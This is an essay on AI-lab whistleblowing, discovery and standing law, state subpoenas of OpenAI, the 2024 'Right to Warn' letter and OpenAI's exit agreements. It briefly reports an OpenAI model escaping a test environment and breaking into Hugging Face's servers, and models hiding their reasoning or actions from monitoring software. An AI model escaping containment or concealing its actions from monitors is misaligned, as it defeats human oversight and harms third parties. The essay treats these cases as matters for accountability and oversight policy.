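# Insider whistleblowing as a substitute for court discovery in exposing AI developers' safety conduct

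## What court discovery yields and why AI insiders are asked to supply it

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who tells a person able to act, inside or outside it, about suspected wrongdoing or danger. In artificial intelligence, the people placed to do this are current and former employees and contractors ("insiders") of the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They report on a developer's safety conduct, which is what the company does, as distinct from what it says it does, about the risks of its models when testing, monitoring and securing them and deciding whether to release them.

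In some older industries, the public learned about companies' safety conduct largely from lawsuits. During the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, the plaintiff can force a company to hand over internal records and can question its staff under oath. But a plaintiff normally needs an injury to sue, so no one can use discovery to investigate a model that might one day help to kill thousands of people but has so far hurt nobody. Developers do publish safety reports and accounts of incidents, but they choose what goes into them, which leaves their staff as the remaining source. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue for a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers, roughly on the ground that employees see the risks before anyone else does.

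### How a lawsuit opens a company's files

An American civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's outline of the process, the complaint describes the plaintiff's injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for a remedy.

The defendant often tries to end the case there with a motion to dismiss. The U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual grounds: the court has no authority over the case, the plaintiff did not deliver the papers properly, the law recognises no such claim, or the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. When ruling on the motion, a federal judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, but they must be specific enough to make the claim plausible. So the plaintiff needs to know something about what happened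 inside the company before getting any power to find out more.

If the case survives, each side can demand information from the other. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions*, a guide for the public, describes the tools: written questions that the other side must answer under oath, demands for documents, and depositions. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial while a court reporter records every word. The federal rule on scope, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, allows discovery of "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense", provided that the demand is proportionate to what is at stake. Privileged matter is mostly communication between a company and its lawyers. A plaintiff who sues over one safety test can therefore get the developer's emails about that test, including embarrassing ones,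 but cannot search its servers at will.

Material obtained in discovery does not automatically become public. Companies commonly ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Judges often grant these orders to protect trade secrets, and an AI developer could argue with some justification that its test results and training methods qualify. The public sees the material mainly when a party files it with the court or introduces it as a trial exhibit. U.S. Courts warns reporters that they have no right to attend depositions and that evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. It also warns that the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial and that settlements often keep evidence out of public view.

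Tobacco litigation shows how much discovery can still yield. In 1994 American states began to sue cigarette makers for the cost of treating smokers, and the 1998 settlements required the companies to make public the files they had produced in those cases (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *Litigation Documents*). An anonymous leak in 1994 had exposed a few thousand pages. By 2011 the archive at the University of California, San Francisco, held 79 million pages obtained through litigation (UCSF, 2011). By July 2024 the total was 100,922,458, including papers from the e-cigarette maker Juul (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents*). Researchers have used the archive's memos, letters and reports to reconstruct how the industry worked. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* traces how company scientists,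 lawyers and executives coordinated their presentations to an expert committee on tobacco harm reduction. The archive is incomplete, however. The companies withheld drafts of some of those presentations as privileged or confidential, and *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its own findings as conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents.

### Why a future catastrophe gives nobody a case

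The smokers were already ill when the states sued, and existing harm matters for standing in federal court. Under *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading recent decision on standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, particular to that plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant likely caused the injury and that a court order would likely remedy it.

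TransUnion, a credit agency, had marked 8,185 people in its files as potential matches to names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose marked reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses could sue. The other 6,332 had the same misleading mark, but the Court held that they could not sue because TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period at issue. The Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

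A safety test that a developer skipped, on a model that has not yet harmed anyone, closely resembles the letter in the drawer. Congress could not fix this simply by letting any citizen sue. The Court gave the example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of a federal law. The neighbour can sue in federal court, but a resident of Hawaii who merely objects to the breach cannot, even if a statute allows it.

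People who want a court to prevent harm rather than award money may seek an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". This is probably the best route for a plaintiff worried about an AI catastrophe, but the plaintiff would still struggle to meet the standard. The danger threatens almost everyone, so it is hard to show an injury particular to the plaintiff. To show that the danger is imminent, the plaintiff would want the developer's test results, which discovery was supposed to provide. As for damages, the Court found persuasive TransUnion's argument that if the risk turns into harm, the victim can sue then. That is sensible enough for credit reports, but it would delay discovery of an AI developer's files until after the catastrophe that people wanted to use them to prevent.

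State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous. But the plaintiff still needs a claim that the law recognises, and the obvious one, negligence, requires actual damage. A breach of statute might serve instead, but as Sayidali and colleagues point out, many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. An investor who lost money by relying on a false statement about safety might well have a case, and discovery with it, but that discovery would reach the company's safety records only as far as they bore on the statement and the loss.

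### Subpoenas that need no injured plaintiff

Public authorities do not have to wait for a victim. They can use an investigative subpoena to demand records before anyone files a lawsuit. In *TransUnion*, the Court gave a constitutional reason for treating officials differently from private plaintiffs. It said the executive branch should decide how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, because private plaintiffs are not accountable to voters.

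In the United States, some federal agencies and state attorneys general hold this power. California's version is fairly typical. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 11180* lets the head of each state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and violations of law, and *Government Code section 11181* lets that official summon witnesses, demand documents, administer oaths and submit written questions. District attorneys also have the subpoena power, according to a California Department of Justice opinion.

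States have now subpoenaed AI developers several times. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In July, an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Alabama issued a subpoena over the break-in on 20 August, and California served one on 29 September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). California sued OpenAI in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

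The Alabama order is public and shows how far such a demand can go. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes sixteen requests. OpenAI must describe every safety measure around the test that led to the break-in, produce all documents about those measures, and hand over records of any other unauthorised intrusion by its models. It must also name every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents. If the company has destroyed a relevant document, it must say who did so, when and why. The subpoena ends with a form on which an employee swears that the search was diligent and complete, that the company has withheld only privileged material, and that the documents are authentic. Alabama issued the subpoena before deciding whether there was anything to sue over.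 The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said the purpose was to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws.

An investigative subpoena can do most of what discovery does, but getting one issued is difficult. An official has to suspect a breach of a law that the office enforces, know enough to ask, and want to ask. The Alabama and California subpoenas followed a break-in that OpenAI had itself announced. If a developer skips a test and no incident follows, it has nothing to announce, and an attorney general has little reason to ask unless someone inside mentions it. The answers also go to the attorney general's office, which may never publish them.

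### Four things an insider can supply

Whistleblowers can contribute quite different things. Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one without running the test. An employee who knows this might offer any of the following.

An insider may offer a judgement or warning, such as "Releasing that model without the weapons test was reckless, and I expect the company to do it again." This could show whether somebody with relevant knowledge is worried. It gives outsiders a reason to investigate, but very little they could check.

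An insider might give an account of particular events, such as "On 3 March my manager told four of us that we would release the model without the weapons test, because the test would take nine days." This provides a date, a decision, a motive and three other people to ask. The account could settle what the manager said and when, but not by itself whether the test took place, since another team might have run it without the speaker's knowledge.

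One kind of evidence is documents, such as a release checklist on which the line for the weapons test reads "waived". If the checklist is genuine, it could settle what the company recorded at the time, whatever anyone remembers or says later. A reader would still want to know whether a later version exists.

An insider might file a formal complaint with the attorney general, saying that a company publicly claims to have tested a model for weapons risks but did not. The complaint proves no more than the evidence attached to it, but it could determine whether an official with the power to demand the rest opens an investigation. That depends heavily on the law. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a study of California's 2025 statute on advanced AI, the research group LawAI finds that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has violated a law. Here, the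 false public statement might be the violation. If the developer had made no claim about testing, the model would be just as dangerous, but the complaint would be much weaker.

### What discovery does, and what insiders would have to replace

Discovery performs five functions that are easy to confuse. One is compulsion. The company must answer, and a judge can punish it for refusing. Another is completeness. A proper request covers all the relevant records, including those that help the company, and the company's lawyers must disclose what they withhold as privileged. Complete records would show whether another team ran the imagined test a week later or nobody ever ran it.

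A company can hardly disown records produced in discovery, because they come from its own files, often with metadata showing who wrote each one, who kept it and when it was last changed. Witnesses in depositions testify under oath, so they risk prosecution for perjury if they lie, and the transcript records exactly what they said.

Informing the public is what discovery does worst. Protective orders, closed depositions and settlements all limit what the public sees, and the tobacco papers are open to everyone largely because the states bargained for public access. An insider who talks to a newspaper reaches the public immediately but cannot make the company produce anything.

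Like any private person, an insider cannot compel disclosure and can at most prompt an authority or a court that has that power. Whether an insider can provide the other four functions of discovery (completeness, authenticity, the oath and publicity) depends on what the insider saw or kept, whether others can check it, and what contracts and statutes allow the insider to say.

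## Warning about risks that break no law: the June 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that their contracts stopped them from telling the public about dangers they saw at work, and that whistleblower law gave them little protection because many of those dangers broke no law. They asked AI companies to promise four things.

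The letter grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the company's governance division, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would develop AI responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him equity he had already earned. The news site Vox exposed those terms in May. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, also left that month. Kokotajlo and others who had recently resigned then organised the letter, and the *New York Times* broke the news of it, according to VentureBeat (2024).

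Eleven of the signatories were from OpenAI, four of them current employees, and two were from Google DeepMind, one of them a current employee. Seven signed by name. The other six, including all four current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a developer to sign by name. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary *OpenAI #8* (2024) quotes Nanda as saying he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He said he signed because he thought any company trying to build human-level AI should have to earn public trust, and because he did not want the letter to single out OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

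### The argument

The signatories began by saying that developers have information outsiders lack about what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how likely various kinds of harm are. In 2024 developers had only weak duties to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer the information, and did not think unusual corporate structures would change the incentives enough.

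The letter concluded that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. This was truer in 2024 than it is now, since states have begun to subpoena developers and California's SB 53 requires large ones to publish some safety information. But the claim still seems about right for dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

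Confidentiality agreements bar staff from revealing non-public information to anyone except, in the signatories' words, "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the AI evaluator METR, pointed out in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that these agreements already forbid criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company. A non-disparagement agreement therefore matters only for criticism based on public information. If a company drops its non-disparagement agreements, people can call it reckless but still can't disclose the inside information that led them to think so.

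Barnes also listed pressures that aren't written into any contract. A developer can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. The letter's promises might deter the worst of this, but a company can hardly promise to stay keen to work with someone who criticizes it.

### Dangerous conduct that is legal

The letter's last premise is that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal activity, while the signatories were worried about risks that nobody had yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, publicly made the same point, that an employee's right to report crimes does not cover unsafe conduct that is lawful.

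Sayidali and colleagues describe gaps in American whistleblower protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees. Federal protections for private employees generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

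They use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the problem. If an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them. Even Alabama's attorney general needed a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken a law, so it seems unreasonable to expect an engineer to have identified the right statute before anything happened.

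Legislators could close the gap by regulating the dangerous conduct, so that anyone reporting it would be reporting a violation. Mowshowitz counts this as a benefit of regulation even where the rules are hard to enforce. Legislators could instead protect warnings about danger directly. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to people who work on AI. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still considering that August. SB 53 closes part of the gap in California, but only for much larger dangers.

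The scope of a danger standard would be unclear too. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, 2025) that "public health" might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover, for instance, an AI system's power to persuade people.

### The four promises

The signatories addressed companies, which could act without waiting for a legislature. They asked each developer to commit to the following:

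1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks. It will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits, such as equity an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a process through which current and former employees can raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise. The process must be *verifiably* anonymous, so employees do not have to take the company's word for it.
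3. It will support a culture of open criticism and allow current and former employees to raise such concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, so long as this appropriately protects trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

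The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Under the promise about such information, employees should first use the company's anonymous process if it has an adequate one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They may publish confidential information only if that process fails. Until the company has such a process, they remain free to go straight to the public.

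Under the letter's terms, a company could protect its secrets by building an adequate channel for concerns, because staff would then have to use it before going to a newspaper. A hotline that ends at the company's own legal or compliance department would not be enough, since the channel has to reach people outside the company. However, the signatories did not define "adequate" or "failed", or say who decides.

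### Two hard cases

An engineer might think her company is about to release a model recklessly because, in an internal test, the model hid what it was doing from the software that monitors it. The release would break no law or public promise.

Under the letter's terms, the employee could publicly call the release reckless and keep her equity. She could also send the test results anonymously to the board, a regulator and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If the board read them, disagreed with her and released the model, her right to publish them would depend on what it means for this process to fail. If it fails only when nobody considers her concern, she would have to keep the test confidential. If it fails whenever the danger remains, anyone the board overrules could publish, which is roughly what the letter's critics feared. The independent organisation could probably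 best resolve this by judging whether the board's answer was reasonable, but the letter does not explicitly give it that role.

Employees have recently faced a similar choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training to improve security. The sources did not have to allege that anyone had broken a law, and anonymity gave them some protection from their employers.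 But the article gave only general descriptions of models hiding their reasoning, not the test records an outsider would need to judge how serious the problem was.

The letter's proposals work less well when an employee's evidence is itself dangerous. Suppose he finds a hole in the security around a model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy, and his managers refuse to fix it. Publishing the details would help a thief. The promise about open criticism makes an exception for trade secrets and intellectual property, but an unpatched hole is not obviously either. The signatories said that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Yet if the company has no adequate process, the letter leaves him free to go to the public, with no separate exception for details that would help an attacker. It mostly relies on his judgment to tell the public only that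 a serious hole exists and to give the details to someone who can get it fixed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he was punished for taking a concern to the board. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises, he wrote a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage and shared it with the board after a security incident. He says he received a formal warning for this, and that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. If his account is accurate, it was not safe to raise concerns under one's own name even with the board, which helps to explain why the letter's signatories wanted anonymity.

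### Objections and replies

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint in the *New York Times* report that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo had said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also complained that letters like this one rarely connect broad fears to particular products and decisions.

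A plausible explanation, which Platformer also gave, is that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders cannot test this, because a person with damning evidence and a confidentiality agreement would write much the same letter as a person with the agreement and no evidence. The letter is poor evidence that any developer had behaved recklessly in 2024, and Nanda, at least, did not intend it as such. It asked for permission to report concerns, and its argument rests on claims about contracts and law that outsiders can check. William Saunders, another signatory, gave a Senate committee more detail that September.

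Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, made the more serious complaint that the promise about confidential information would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought the signatories should have asked only for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. He also thought they were endangering a useful informal bargain, in which AI companies let their staff talk openly about catastrophe as long as they kept company secrets. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later denounce the launch.

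Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. Colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, even though she might delay the launch, because they wanted to hear about serious concerns and trusted her to be reasonable. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, answered the broader point with an example. OpenAI had a good written framework for testing dangerous capabilities, but the team applying it might not get enough time. If the company broke its commitment, an employee who noticed could report it only to the company.

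Achiam's narrower proposal seems to fail in Hilton's example, because the fact that the public needs, that the team did not have time to finish the tests, is confidential. But Achiam was right that the letter's wording is loose. Mowshowitz thought that the other three promises should be uncontroversial, and that this one went too far but did not amount to carte blanche. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and suggested that even if companies fire employees who sound an alarm, they should at least not sue or blacklist them.

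The signatories argued that companies have strong incentives to avoid oversight, yet they asked those companies to accept it voluntarily. Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University, told TechRepublic (2024) that she saw little chance of large technology firms agreeing to such terms and enforcing them. She expected employees' letters to achieve little unless the press and the public added pressure.

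Companies could also point to their internal hotlines. OpenAI had opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the letter, and Askell mentioned a similar hotline at Anthropic for breaches of its safety policy. But these hotlines sent reports back to the company, which was what the signatories had complained about. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that reporting internally can itself be risky, citing research that found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may largely reflect how many people report internally first, so it does not show that reporting externally is safer, but it does suggest that employees who use an internal hotline still need protection from retaliation.

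### What developers have adopted

OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing its whistleblowing rules. It released a three-page policy in October 2024, the first from a leading AI developer, and replaced it with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. They do not have to allege a violation, so an engineer who thinks a lawful release is reckless can use the policy. Staff can report anonymously, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate.

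OpenAI's compliance team reviews the concern with experts and decides whether to pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. The team may instead conclude that the right people are already making the decision. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation. A credible report of misconduct, by contrast, is assigned an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people.

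Staff may also report to any government authority without telling OpenAI first, including to California's attorney general about potentially catastrophic safety issues. The policy does not offer the independent expert organisation that the letter proposed. It lists unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. In its announcement of the revised policy (2026), OpenAI adds that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

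Only the policy's appendix for the European Union mentions protection for going public. EU law may protect people who go public if they reported a concern and appropriate action was not taken in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably fear that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions are close to the order of channels in the letter. But the protection comes from EU law rather than from OpenAI, and it applies to reports of potential breaches of that law, so it does not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

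AIWI judged that the new version fully or partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations. It still found no appeals process, no clear independence from management, and no language making the promise against retaliation legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires. Whether OpenAI has kept that promise is now in dispute. In autumn 2026 it fired three employees who say they were punished for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

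Anthropic had published a narrower policy by January 2026. According to AIWI's analysis, staff can use an outside company's software to report anonymously that Anthropic may have breached its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. The policy therefore covers legal conduct that breaks Anthropic's own rules, but it may not help an employee who thinks a release is reckless even though it follows them. Anthropic has said that other internal policies cover other misconduct, and it has described further channels for safety concerns.

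Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by then. Google has also been slow to give up non-disparagement agreements. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that DeepMind staff were petitioning against a clause that forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026) reports that Google had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one who thought that if Google could not enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

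The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' whistleblowing policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored individual items up to 10. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged between 4.7 and 4.9, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored between 0 and 0.5. The scores are from November 2025, before OpenAI's revision.

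It is harder to find out whether any of these channels work. AIWI's *AI Companies* compared six developers and found that none published the outcomes of internal reports. When AIWI campaigned for more openness, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not name the company to Transformer because he still hoped to work with it.

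## Agreements that kept departing staff silent, and the complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. It told those who hesitated that they could lose equity they had already earned. Vox published the terms that month, and within a week OpenAI had dropped them and begun releasing former staff from their agreements. One or more insiders also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's contracts illegally kept staff from reporting wrongdoing to the government.

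### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI paid many of its staff mostly in equity, a stake in the company's future profits. Equity "vests" in stages as an employee works, and employees normally regard vested equity as pay that already belongs to them. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that OpenAI organised.

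Departing OpenAI employees received a separation letter and a general release, in which a person gives up legal claims against an employer, usually in return for extra money such as severance pay. OpenAI offered them only the equity they had already earned. According to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, the letter gave them 60 days to sign "in order to retain such Units".

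In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to sign before the papers expired. When one employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another employee wanted two more weeks, a representative said that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten vested equity.

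The release did much more than waive legal claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces its main clauses. Signers promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. Signers also had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises would owe OpenAI whatever damages it suffered.

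A court might not have enforced the whole agreement. Beth Barnes, who signed when she left, wrote under the post that she had assumed it could not possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that lawyers had since told her it was probably unenforceable. But an employee with seven days and no lawyer would have had trouble working that out, and fear of a lawsuit could keep people quiet even if OpenAI would have lost.

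The secrecy clause also made the silence of former staff hard to interpret. Someone who had signed OpenAI's release would not criticise the company's safety conduct even if they had a serious complaint, and could not tell anyone why, so outsiders might reasonably but wrongly infer that they had none. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and its list included people who later worked at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. One commenter doubted that the agreements constrained such people much, since officials have other reasons not to disparage companies in public.

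### What Kokotajlo risked by refusing

Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign the agreement. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, his family had at most about $350,000 in other assets.

The expected cost of refusing depended on how likely OpenAI was to carry out its threat, which he could not know. Even a one-in-four chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $500,000, more than everything else the family owned. The units might also have become far more valuable. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in 2024 and at around $1 trillion by the time it filed to go public in 2026.

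He kept the right to criticise OpenAI, though the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him. He said at the time that he did not yet know what he wanted to say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. Because he had never promised to keep the exit agreement secret, he could confirm publicly that it existed and what he had expected it to cost him.

He seems to have kept the equity. Later that May, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed.

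### What OpenAI's leaders said, and what they had signed

Kelsey Piper (2024) first reported on the agreement, which she had seen herself, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May 2024. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

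Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that OpenAI had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. He added that a team had been fixing the paperwork over the past month. In an internal message leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

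On 22 May Vox published the documents. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling employees that they had to sign the release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that managed staff equity. The papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days, reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed, and decide who could take part in tender offers.

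The documents showed that OpenAI had put the threat to cancel equity in writing, that its staff had used the threat to hurry people into signing, and that senior executives had signed the terms. Exit papers from as late as 29 April 2024 still contained those terms, so if Kwon's dates are right, OpenAI kept using them after its team had noticed the problem.

The incorporation papers Altman signed did not settle whether he knew about the clauses. A chief executive can sign such papers without reading every clause, although these were unusual enough that one might have expected a lawyer to point them out. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon apologized but did not answer the question. In a lawsuit, an opposing lawyer could have asked Altman in a deposition what he had read and who had explained it to him, though his conversations with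 OpenAI's lawyers would probably have been privileged.

The documents also did not show that OpenAI had ever cancelled anyone's equity. Its denial may well be true, but it left out a second threat. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and sent new papers warning that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but might have no way to sell them, and Altman could truthfully say that nobody had taken them away. Vox could not establish who had authorised this second threat.

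### The release, and what OpenAI could still do

Altman and other executives faced questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement promises and would remove the clause from future exit papers. It made an exception for mutual promises, in which OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Senior staff who negotiated their own terms are the most likely to have such agreements, and they may also know the most.

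In some of the emails, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" any part of the agreement. In others, it released people only from the promises not to disparage it or solicit its staff and customers. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Another former employee noticed that the email lifted the promise not to criticise OpenAI but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so the employee could not safely say that OpenAI had granted a release. The employee asked for permission, and OpenAI gave it. The secrecy promise may partly explain why only five people had publicly reported being released when the LessWrong post appeared.

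OpenAI also still controlled who could sell their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that in at least two past tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, usually months later. Former employees who had joined competitors sold through a separate process. To take part, people had to comply with company policies "as determined by OpenAI".

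Another clause allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" at any time. This alarmed people who had told the tax authorities, each time they received units, that the fair market value was $0. OpenAI told CNBC it had never forced a repurchase at $0 and had offered all eligible current and former staff the same price regardless of what they had signed. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said private companies commonly give themselves wide discretion over repurchases. That is fair, but OpenAI, unlike most of them, had just tried to make the right to sell conditional on silence.

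Later in June OpenAI gave up most of this control. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), the company set the same sales limit for current and former staff, stopped excluding people who worked for competitors, and said it would not enforce the repurchase clause. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy. OpenAI did not say whether former staff could join its "donation rounds", in which employees gave equity to charity and received a tax benefit. Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to a tender offer that December.

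A more recent case suggests that former staff with unsold equity now feel freer to speak. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company went public. The next morning he told former colleagues online that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised them to sell if they could. He was criticising valuations, not safety, but the old release would have made such a public remark risky.

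### Anthropic, Google and other developers

In mid-2024 critics alleged that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission, and that it had never tied them to vested equity.

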